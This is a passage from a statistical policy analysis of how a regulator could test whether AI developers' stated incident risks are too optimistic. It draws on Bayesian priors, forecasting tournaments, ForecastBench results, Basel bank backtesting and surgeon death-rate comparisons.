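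Another version comes from a Vilnius University thesis, *Posterior-Based Estimation and Benchmark-Based Validation of Probability of Default* (Komarovaitė, 2026). It calculates the probability that the true default rate is above the bank's figure and uses traffic lights too: green up to 50%, yellow up to 75% and red beyond that. Because real loan data are confidential, Komarovaitė simulated two portfolios over ten years, one with a few defaults and one with none. In the portfolio with a few defaults, the bank's stated risk was about 3% a year, and the probability that this was too low stayed below 10% every year. In the portfolio with none, the stated risk was about 1%, and the probability that this was too low was between 6% and 11% in individual years and close to zero for the ten years together.

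The thesis compares two priors, a flat one that treats every default rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and a "conservative" one that favors high rates. They gave almost the same estimates, such as 1.125% and 1.139% for the first portfolio in 2015. This is weak evidence that the choice of prior doesn't matter, because the conservative prior is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the default rate, and barely differs from flat until p is large. Neither prior carries much information about rates near 1%. The assumed correlation between borrowers' assets mattered far more. When Komarovaitė doubled it, the probability that the bank's figure was too low rose from 13% to about 55% for the safest class of borrowers in the first portfolio. The bank's figures were also random numbers, so the simulations don't show how often the traffic lights would catch a real understatement.

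A flat prior would be a poor choice for AI developers, because four forecasts a year provide far less data than hundreds of loans. The prior starts from an average risk of 50% per event, which for a stated 3.3% means k = 15. Even with no events, the developer would be red after the first year, at 84%, yellow after the second and green only after the fifth. A prior on k avoids this because it starts from the developer's own number and assigns probabilities to how wrong that number might be.

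### Learning from the other developers

The regulator could also take its prior from the rest of the industry. In a hierarchical model, each developer has its own k, and all five values come from a common distribution whose mean and spread the regulator estimates from the data. The model pulls each developer's estimate towards the group mean, an effect called shrinkage. The pull is strong when the developers seem alike or when a developer's own record is short.

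Suppose four of the five developers have k = 3 and the fifth is honest (k = 1), so the average is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. Even if the regulator knew both numbers, a gamma model would overestimate the honest developer's k. The next table shows that developer's estimated k after one event in three years, four in ten and eight in 20. The third column shows the estimates if the regulator believes the standard deviation is twice its true value.

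| Years | Estimate with the true spread (0.8) | Estimate with twice the spread (1.6) | Its own record alone (n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

After three years, if the regulator multiplied every stated risk by the estimated k, it would treat the honest developer's 10% as 22%, mostly because of what that developer's competitors had done.

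A lot therefore depends on the spread between developers, which is hard to estimate from only five. Even if the regulator knew all five values of k exactly, and they followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the group's standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. In reality the regulator sees only counts, which also vary by luck. After ten years, luck alone gives the ratio n/m a standard deviation of 1.5 for a developer with k = 3, almost twice the true spread between developers. The counts could easily suggest large differences between five identical developers, and they could also hide real differences that are just as large.

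Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that the data can never rule out a spread of zero between groups. With a flat prior on the standard deviation, a Bayesian model needs at least three groups to give a usable answer, and with four or five he worries that it will overestimate the spread and shrink the group estimates too little. In his example of coaching programs for a college admission test at eight schools, a flat prior left a wide range of plausible spreads, mostly below 20 points. Two inverse-gamma priors that analysts had used as neutral constrained the answer strongly.

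More recent work also gives reasons to avoid priors meant to be neutral. In simulations for *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025), extremely vague priors occasionally produced absurdly large estimates of the spread. *3 new priors you can't do without*, a post on Gelman's blog, recommends an informative prior because in practice there are rarely enough groups to do without one. If a regulator oversees five developers, its own opinion about how much developers differ will therefore largely determine how much the others' optimism raises the estimate for the honest one.

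Shrinkage reduces the average error over the whole group, which is a good reason to use it when setting safety margins for the industry, but it is a bad basis for accusing anyone. It also makes a lone optimist look less optimistic than it is. If four developers are honest and one has k = 3, the true average k is 1.4 and the standard deviation is again 0.8. After ten years and four events, the model would estimate the optimist's k at 2.0. Because the optimist has stated so little risk, its own record gets only 38% of the weight, against 65% for each honest developer.

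A different shape for the group distribution gives more accurate estimates for outliers. Suppose the regulator assumes that every developer either is honest or has k = 3, and that four in five are optimistic. After ten years with four events, the honest developer's Bayes factor for optimism is 0.027. With prior odds of 4 to 1, this gives a 10% probability of optimism and an estimated k of 1.2, instead of 1.8. After three years with one event, however, the probability is still 52%. The regulator would also have to know in advance that developers come in only these two kinds.

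### Item response models

Forecasting researchers use hierarchical models to compare people who answered different questions. They borrowed the idea from school testing, where item response theory estimates a pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In the usual version, the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted this to Brier scores. In their model, a forecaster's estimated skill depends on a weighted sum of Brier scores, in which questions that discriminate well count for more.

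The model was fitted to data from 241 very active volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who had predicted 157 yes-or-no events. Its skill estimates separated superforecasters from the others by 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for average Brier scores. For the 130 volunteers who also took part the following year, the skill estimates explained 39% of the variation in their new Brier scores. Their old Brier scores explained 37%, so the simple average provided most of the benefit of this much more complicated model.

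The method works well even when many forecasts are missing. In simulations with 300 forecasters, the correlation between true and estimated skill was 0.97 with complete data and 0.85 to 0.88 when Bo and colleagues deleted 80% of the forecasts. They then fitted the model to a sparser dataset of 393 people and 244 events, with about 40% of the forecasts missing, and got similar results.

But every event in the first data set had forecasts from at least 69 people. That overlap lets the model separate a question's difficulty from a forecaster's skill. Developers that forecast only their own incidents have no overlap, and Abaluck's outside evaluators would number far fewer than 69.

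The model also fitted poorly for 13 of the 32 events that broke with the status quo, compared with 7 of the 120 that didn't. The poorly fitting events had low discrimination, so they had little effect on anyone's skill estimate. An AI security incident is a break with the status quo, so giving such events little weight would discard most of the evidence of optimism. Bo and colleagues also rounded every forecast to the nearest 20 percentage points to speed up the calculation, which makes a forecast of 1% the same as one of 9%.

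### Questions with known answers

Most of the delay in these methods comes from waiting for events. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model, which Calleo studied, avoids this delay by using questions with known answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

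The calibration score measures how surprising the actual pattern would be for such an expert. With N questions, s for the observed share in each range and p for the expected share, the model calculates

2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up the probability of a value at least this large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For example, an expert who answers ten questions and has five true values in each middle range scores 0.55. One who has three in the lower middle range, four in the upper middle range and three above the high value scores 0.06. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product is the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Experts below a cut-off get no weight at all. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets nine times the weight of the second because of three answers.

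Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and only 7 to 17 test questions. They weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the questions and tested the weighted forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies because they gave narrower ranges. On calibration alone, the performance-weighted forecasts did worse than equally weighted ones on new questions, and in one study their overall score was worse no matter how many questions were used to set the weights.

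With so few questions, leaving out just one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, as Colson and Cooke point out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments. The experts' weights are even less reliable when the questions are related. When Calleo allowed for a plausible amount of this dependence in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

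The method does catch large errors. Colson and Cooke report in *expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. A regulator could use the method to screen outside evaluators or a developer's risk staff within days, perhaps by asking how many serious vulnerabilities each lab fixed last quarter. That might reveal people who are sincerely overconfident, but it wouldn't reveal a company that knows its risk is 10% and reports 3.3%, since nobody has a reason to misstate last quarter's vulnerabilities. An AI evaluator might also have seen the answers in its training data.

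### Who chooses the prior?

A developer that loses its license because of a Bayesian estimate will object that the regulator's prior decided the case, and on a record as short as ten years the objection is largely correct. After four events in ten years against a forecast of 1.33, the skeptical regulator thinks there is a 67% chance that the true risk is more than twice the stated one, while the trusting regulator thinks there is a 17% chance.

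The regulator could publish only the Bayes factor and let readers apply their own prior odds. For this record the factor is 5.6 in favor of k = 3, but it depends on which k the regulator chooses. It is 4.2 for k = 2, 3.0 for k = 5 and 0.06 for k = 10. The regulator would do better to publish the whole list, so readers could see that no value of k is favored by more than 5.6 to 1. It would still have to decide how to act on that evidence.

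The regulator could instead fix one prior for all developers before any outcomes are known. That prevents it from choosing a prior to suit a company it dislikes, though the choice still has consequences. Suppose the rule is to investigate a developer if its estimated k is above 2 after ten years. For a stated expected count of 1.33, the skeptical prior leads to an investigation after three events and the trusting one only after seven:

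| | Skeptical prior | Trusting prior |
|---|---|---|
| Events needed | 3 | 7 |
| Honest developers investigated | 15% | less than 0.1% |
| Developers with k = 3 investigated | 76% | 11% |

Choosing a prior thus amounts to choosing a cut-off, and the regulator can publish a table like this one before it commits to a prior. Companies and the public could then debate how many false alarms are acceptable, which is easier to discuss than the parameters of a gamma distribution. If the regulator applies the rule every year, the false alarm rates rise, as with any repeated test.

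A regulator may not need to settle whether a developer is optimistic to decide whether to require a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an incident that costs $1 billion, and the developer states that chance as 3.3% a year. If the true chance is k times the stated one, the safeguard saves an expected $16.7 million times k each year. If it costs $20 million a year, it is worth requiring whenever the estimate of k is above 1.2. After three years the two regulators' estimates are 2.1 and 1.1, so they disagree about requiring it. After ten years their estimates are 2.6 and 1.5, and both would require it, even though they are still far from agreeing on whether k is above 2. If the safeguard cost $35 million a year, they would still disagree about requiring it after 35 years.

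Expected loss is best suited to justifying precautions that are cheap compared with the harm, because almost any reasonable prior then supports them. It is much less suitable for justifying fines or public accusations of dishonesty. It is fair to ask an honest developer to pay for a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, but a 67% probability that depends on the regulator's prior is a poor reason to punish that developer.

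## What simulations and forecasting tournaments show

In forecasting tournaments, many people answer the same questions, mostly about events that are much more common than AI incidents. Track records build up faster under these conditions, but it still often takes hundreds of questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

### Two forecasters in an ideal world

Nikos Bosse, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, simulated the simplest case in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* (2023). The simulation has three steps:

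1. Draw 1,000 true probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and decide at random whether each event happens.
2. Let a perfect forecaster state the true probabilities. For four noisy forecasters, convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, and convert back.
3. Give everyone a logarithmic score and run a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two forecasters on the same questions is larger than luck would explain.

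Bosse ran this simulation 1,000 times and varied the number of questions. He added the noise to the log odds because a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of opinion than a move from 50% to 55%.

The perfect forecaster's average score was 0.501 and the noisiest one's was 0.581. With 100 questions, which Bosse considers large for a tournament, the test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster half as noisy, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time.

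A normal approximation gives nearly the same percentages. It implies that, for 80% power, the t-test would need about 220 questions against the noisiest forecaster, 800 against the one with half as much noise, and 2,100 when the noise is 0.3.

MacKay gets similar numbers without a simulation. If every event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating one who always says 50% over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

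### Rare events and consistent bias

Developers' risk forecasts differ from Bosse's setup because the events are rare and the suspected error always goes in the same direction.

The test takes longer when the events are rare. For a given amount of noise, the number of questions needed is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability of the event. A test using events with a true probability of 10% takes almost twice as many questions as one using Bosse's mix of probabilities, and a test using 1% events takes about 17 times as many.

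A consistent bias is easier to detect than noise if the regulator compares the number of events with the number forecast. Optimism lowers every forecast, so events tend to exceed the forecast count. Noise raises some forecasts and lowers others, which leaves the expected count roughly right, so counting events reveals little. If a developer states 3.3% when the true risk is 10%, the regulator needs about 90 forecasts to detect the bias by counting events. With a one-sided paired t-test against an honest forecaster, it would need about 370, because that test measures whether the honest forecasts score better, as in the earthquake comparison.

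The t-test can also fail badly on a short record. A developer in the reference case has a 12% chance of having no events in five years. If none occur, the optimist will have scored better on all 20 forecasts, by almost the same amount each time, and the t-test result will look like overwhelming evidence for the optimist.

An optimist with k = 3 gets a better score than an honest forecaster 25% of the time across 50 forecasts of events with a true probability of 10%. That is about as often as Bosse's half-as-noisy forecaster beat the perfect one. If the true probability is 1%, the optimist gets the better score about 60% of the time.

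### Why the winner is seldom the best

Luck matters even more when there are many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and this amount rose evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

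This happens because the best contestants state nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their errors differ, and a few will happen to err in the direction of what occurred.

Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% for each event averages 26, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and so has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who randomly says 30% or 70% averages 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among 300 contestants, the luckiest would score around 23. The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. If even the best contestants are off by 10 or 15 percentage points, accurate contestants are more likely to win than inaccurate ones, though by less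 than most people would guess.

With only five contestants, far fewer rivals can beat the best forecaster by luck. In Aldous's one-on-one results, a perfect forecaster beats rivals with errors of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points in 73%, 87%, 95% and 99% of tournaments. If all five competed together, the perfect forecaster would therefore win between 54% and 73% of the time.

Among risk forecasters, these results apply only to Abaluck's outside evaluators, who would all answer the same questions. The results assume that contestants' errors are independent, which Aldous calls unrealistic because people who rely on the same evidence tend to err in the same direction.

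With rare events and optimistic forecasters, all the contestants depend on the same piece of luck. Suppose five evaluators forecast events with a true probability of 10%, and state 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2% and 1%. The winner then depends only on the number of events:

| | 20 forecasts (all five developers, one year) | 4 forecasts (one developer, one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluator wins | 61% | 34% |
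| Evaluator stating 5% wins | 27% | 0% |
| Evaluator stating 1% wins | 12% | 66% |

If a regulator scored evaluators for one year at a single developer and kept only the top scorer, it would pick the most optimistic evaluator about two times out of three.

### Misreporting in order to win

A prize for the top-ranked forecaster usually encourages more extreme forecasts, but *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can have the opposite incentive. In its example, one contestant knows that each event has a probability of either 10% or 90%, while the others know nothing and say 50%. With 32 or any larger number of events, the informed contestant is more likely to win by reporting 30% and 70% instead. This worsens the contestant's average score but makes it less variable, which protects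 the lead.

MacKay did something similar in his department's 2010 World Cup contest. He was leading with a few matches to go and switched to more cautious forecasts, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds his closest rival was using. He won by 0.002 points per match. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

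The same tactic would lead an honest risk evaluator to understate the risk. Suppose an evaluator believes that each of 20 events has a 10% chance of happening, while its rivals all state 2%. If it reports 10%, at least two events must happen for it to get the best Brier score, which gives it a 61% chance of winning. If it reports 6%, one event is enough, and its chance of winning rises to 88%.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. A regulator can't count on that when evaluators can see each other's forecasts on a shared dashboard.

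Several contest designs try to choose a winner without rewarding misreporting. One, ELF, holds a lottery on each event and gives better forecasts better odds. Contestants then do best by telling the truth, but the lotteries add luck. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, with n contestants, the number of events ELF needs grows like n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest with truthful contestants. *The randomness in prediction tournaments* (de Vries, 2026) simulated a later version meant to reduce the randomness and found that it would need an unrealistically large number of events.

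WOMAC, designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, removes some luck by comparing each forecast with the average forecast of the contestant's most accurate peers instead of with the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% no longer gets a terrible score. In two real contests, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. In de Vries's simulations, WOMAC also picked the best forecaster more often than the lotteries did.

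WOMAC could favor optimists when the events being forecast are rare. After a year without any such event, the peers who stated the lowest risks have the best records, so the method would score an honest evaluator against optimists' forecasts. It also needs a good crowd of forecasters to average. The smallest group in the paper's tests had 100 forecasters, and a regulator might have five.

The timing of payments can create a bias in the other direction. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecaster who prefers money sooner will overstate the probability of outcomes that settle a question early. An incident settles a one-year forecast on the day it happens, while "no incident" can only be confirmed at the end of the year. At a discount rate of 10%, this would raise an honest 10% forecast to only about 10.4%, and the regulator can avoid it by paying everyone at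 the end of the year.

### How much data ForecastBench needed

Abaluck reanalyzed ForecastBench data to see whether AI forecasters had improved. He found that the best models of 2025–26 were more accurate than the best ones from July 2024 (p = 0.013). If there were no real improvement, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 1.3% of the time.

This result draws on thousands of questions. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and half from regularly updated data such as stock prices. Abaluck doesn't give the total number of rounds, but the six rounds in 2025 that link his two periods had about 3,000 questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 33 rounds up to August 2026, or about 16,500 questions, which is an upper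 limit for Abaluck's June paper. The five developers in the reference case would take 150 years to produce even 3,000 forecasts.

The number of rounds also matters, because the same luck can affect many questions asked on the same day. In the six linking rounds, GPT-4.1 scored 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average, but the largest deviation in a single round was 0.026. Abaluck therefore calculated his confidence intervals by resampling whole rounds first and then questions within them. He had only one round for the 2024 side, so resampling can't show how much the results might have differed in another month.

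Picking the model with the best score in each round would reward luck, which is the problem Aldous describes, so he chose the model that had looked best in earlier rounds and scored it on the next one.

Large differences take much less data to detect. In the original *ForecastBench* test, Karger et al. found that expert forecasters outperformed the best AI model across 200 questions (p < 0.001). By July 2026, the gap had mostly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports p-values of 0.14 to 0.41 for the differences between leading systems and superforecasters. This updates Abaluck's June conclusion that models were still behind.

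A high p-value can also mean there isn't enough data. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024. Dominus counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts for them, and one dataset question can produce up to eight forecasts with different deadlines. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market prices that ForecastBench supplies to forecasters. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left less room to improve on the market.

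Metaculus tournaments, with about 100 questions each, show a similar pattern. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of AI systems scored 20 points worse than professional forecasters over 93 questions (95% interval 11 to 29 points). In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, and the interval included zero. About 100 questions were enough to detect the first gap, but not to tell whether the second was real. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a gap of 8.9 points in late 2024 also fell short of significance (p = 0.079).

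Adding forecasters doesn't make up for having few resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on risks such as AI and pandemics. The tournament had 169 participants, but only 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups performed about equally well overall, but with so few outcomes, a moderate difference in skill could easily have gone unnoticed.

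### Can more questions replace more events?

AI systems can now write forecasting questions cheaply. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that generates up to three questions from each news article. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks the questions and looks up the answers. From 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. The researchers estimate that about 96% of these were sound and that the system resolved about 95% correctly.

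That many questions can separate forecasters with similar skill. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149, and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, had 0.155. When the researchers resampled the questions, GPT-5 had the better score in 99.1% of the samples.

Bosse and colleagues looked for questions whose probabilities weren't close to zero or one and whose outcomes were as independent as possible, and 29% of the questions resolved yes. Questions about serious AI incidents don't meet the first condition and may not meet the second. Even in this set, 121 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have decided many of them.

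Adding questions helps only if it adds events, which means asking about smaller incidents. Suppose a developer had to answer 100 such questions a year, 29% of them resolved yes, and the outcomes were independent. If the developer understated every probability by a factor of three, it would take about four months to detect. If the factor were 1.5, it would take less than two years.

A regulator would then know a lot about the developer's bias on small incidents, but it would still have to infer the bias on serious ones. Suppose the logarithms of the two optimism factors are jointly normal across developers, with correlation ρ. Knowing the factor for small incidents exactly would still leave the logarithm of the factor for serious ones with √(1 − ρ²) of its original standard deviation. If ρ is 0.5, that is 87%, so even an unlimited number of small questions would remove only 13% of the uncertainty.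 If ρ is 0.9, they would remove more than half. Nobody knows the correlation for AI developers, and estimating it would require a record of serious incidents.

Small incidents are also hard for an automatic system to resolve. Bosse and colleagues report that their system struggled to confirm that an event had not happened when it would have received little publicity. A minor security failure inside an AI company would probably receive little. If the system searched the web, found nothing and recorded "no", it would make an optimistic developer look accurate. Automatically written questions could shorten the wait only if the regulator had access to the developer's incident logs or the developer had to report even small failures.

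## What other fields found when they checked rare-event forecasts

Bank supervisors, hospitals, NASA and nuclear regulators have all had to judge risk estimates against a small number of bad outcomes. Banking is the closest match to the proposals for AI, because banks estimate their own risk, save money when the estimate is low, and face a formal test of whether it was too low.

### The test for banks

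A large bank holds bonds, shares and currencies whose value changes every day. Each day the bank calculates its *value-at-risk*, a loss that it should have only a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. The bank must hold capital in proportion to this figure, and capital is expensive. A day when the bank loses more than the figure is called an *exception*. An honest bank should average 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

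The international committee of bank supervisors that meets in Basel set out the test in 1996. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the past 250 trading days and repeat the count every quarter. The document includes the error rates for every possible cut-off. Here k is the bank's true exception rate divided by 1%:

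| Exceptions needed to fail | Honest banks that fail | Banks with k = 2 that escape | Banks with k = 3 that escape | Banks with k = 5 that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee used two cut-offs and three zones:

- **Green (0 to 4 exceptions):** nothing happens. The bank's required capital is based on three times its value-at-risk.
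- **Yellow (5 to 9):** the multiplier rises to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
- **Red (10 or more):** the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically, and the supervisor investigates.

The Committee acknowledged at length that the test was weak. It adopted the test anyway because it thought a clear but imperfect rule was better than relying entirely on supervisors' judgment or giving banks no incentive. The penalties also suit a weak test because they are closer to corrections than to punishments. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its figure by about 14% to bring that rate down to 1%. Raising the multiplier of 3 by 14% gives roughly 3.4.

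An honest bank will probably need that leniency at some point. Over ten separate yearly tests, it has a 68% chance of landing in the yellow zone or worse at least once, but only about a 0.3% chance of landing in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone has to prove that its model works, which it can do by explaining each exception or by showing results for individual trading units, so the supervisor doesn't have to judge the model by the number of exceptions alone.

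Catching a bank with k = 3 takes about 15 months by the standards used above for AI developers, compared with 23 years for the reference-case developer.

The present rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keep the same three zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, which is still an increase of a third. If a bank can't produce a profit figure or a risk figure for some day, that day counts as an exception, so losing the data doesn't help the bank. Each trading desk also has its own test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's own model. That limit is very lenient, since by the 1996 error rates a desk with k = 3 has only a 4% chance of exceeding it in a given year.

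### Honest on average, optimistic in a crisis

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected the exceptions that 16 large commercial banks reported between 2002 and 2013. An honest bank would average 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Ratio to the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
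| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| All years | 0.54 | 0.9 |

The banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis, when the figures mattered most. Over the whole period, their forecasts still look honest, even slightly cautious.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern in daily data from five large U.S. banks. Exceptions occurred on 0% to 0.4% of days before June 2007 and on 2.7% to 10% of days during the crisis. Yet over the full period, the exception rates of all but one bank were statistically consistent with 1%. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, had found the pattern earlier in data from six large U.S. banks from 1998 to early 2000. The average exception rate was below 0.5%, and almost all the exceptions came between August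 and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

Slow models explain part of this. Many banks estimate tomorrow's losses from the past few years of prices, so their figures lag when markets suddenly become volatile. Begley and colleagues tested whether banks also understated risk on purpose, which would benefit a bank most when it is short of capital. They compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions than usual in the following quarter, an increase equal to about twice the normal number.

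The researchers also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The researchers argue that a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions, whereas there is no reason for the quality of its model to change at exactly that point. Exceptions come in clusters, so a bank that has just had five might have more for that reason alone. Still, the two results together make a good case that incentives affected the numbers.

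The researchers could find this only because their data covered about 31,000 daily forecasts, across 497 bank-quarters. The five AI developers in the reference case would need more than 1,500 years to make that many.

### When every bank fails at once

In the first quarter of 2020, as the pandemic reached financial markets, nine of the largest U.S. banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, ten times the expected number. Under the rules, exceptions across the industry would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion. U.S. regulators first froze the multipliers, then disregarded every exception between March 6 and March 27 (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, 2021). The Bank of England also gave British banks temporary relief (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020).

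Abboud and colleagues, who were Federal Reserve staff, defend the decision by arguing that the banks' own models had done about as well as could be expected. When they applied standard models to a simple mix of shares and bonds over the same three months, the best had six exceptions and the worst had 11. Raising capital requirements in the middle of a crash could also have forced banks to sell and made the crash worse.

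The Committee had foreseen this in its 1996 rules. It noted that a sudden change in markets can produce many exceptions with the same cause, and that ten of these shouldn't necessarily count as ten separate failures. But it wanted supervisors to make allowances only in extraordinary circumstances. If one attack hit several AI developers in the same month, the developers would make the same argument, and a regulator could respond more easily if it had already decided how to count such an attack.

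A large number of exceptions can also look worse than it is. If their forecasts are honest, 36 banks should have about 23 exceptions in total each quarter. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article on Risk.net, reports that about three dozen U.S. banks had between 10 and 30 in total each quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, after six quarters with no more than seven, and describes some of their models as "found wanting". The later totals are roughly what the banks had forecast, and the earlier ones show that the banks had been too cautious.

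### Can a better test find more?

Counting exceptions can reveal that a model's average exception rate is wrong, but it misses errors in when the exceptions occur. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 days of trading and ran the count test on several flawed models. One assumed constant volatility and set it too low, which works out to a true exception rate of roughly 3%. The test caught it 52% of the time. Another tracked changes in volatility closely but imperfectly, and the test caught it 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a correct model.

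*Measuring Traded Market Risk*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, applied the Basel test to five real portfolios at one Australian bank. Over about two and a half years, losses on three of them exceeded the bank's figure on 4% to 5% of days. In the last 250 days, these three had 10, 6 and 8 exceptions, which put the first in the red zone and the other two in the yellow. So the test flagged all three, but gave only a moderate warning about two portfolios with a k of about 5.

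*Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) compared the count test with tests that look for patterns. The paper simulated profits and losses resembling those of four real trading desks, and forecast the risk with the slow method that many banks use. With 250 days of data and a 10% false alarm rate, the count test rejected the method 7% to 21% of the time. The best alternative, which checks whether exceptions are predictable from the previous day's outcome and the bank's own forecast, rejected it 33% to 47% of the time. With 1,500 days, the best alternative rejected the method 62% to 74% of the time, but the count test did so at most 12% of the time, because the slow method gets the average about right.

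Bank supervisors could therefore learn much more from the data they already have. The same tests would currently be of little use to an AI regulator, because a developer with one event every two and a half years has no clusters to examine.

### Surgeons and their death rates

In June 2013, England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in ten specialties. Here the national average takes the place of the stated probability, because the surgeons hadn't forecast anything. A surgeon whose patients die twice as often as average has a k of 2.

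In a *Lancet* paper that year, Kate Walker, Jenny Neuburger and colleagues estimated how many operations it would take to detect such a surgeon. The table gives their figures for 80% power next to the number a typical surgeon performs. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Operation | Average death rate | Operations needed | Operations per surgeon per year (median) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
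| Heart surgery | 2.7% | 352 | 128 | 3 |
| Hip fracture repair | 8.4% | 102 | 31 | 3 |
| Removal of the stomach or gullet | 6.1% | 148 | 11 | 13 |
| Removal of bowel cancer | 5.1% | 179 | 9 | 20 |

In each row, the required number of operations works out to 17 to 19 deaths for a surgeon whose death rate is double the average. This is close to the 18 events calculated earlier for a developer with k = 2.

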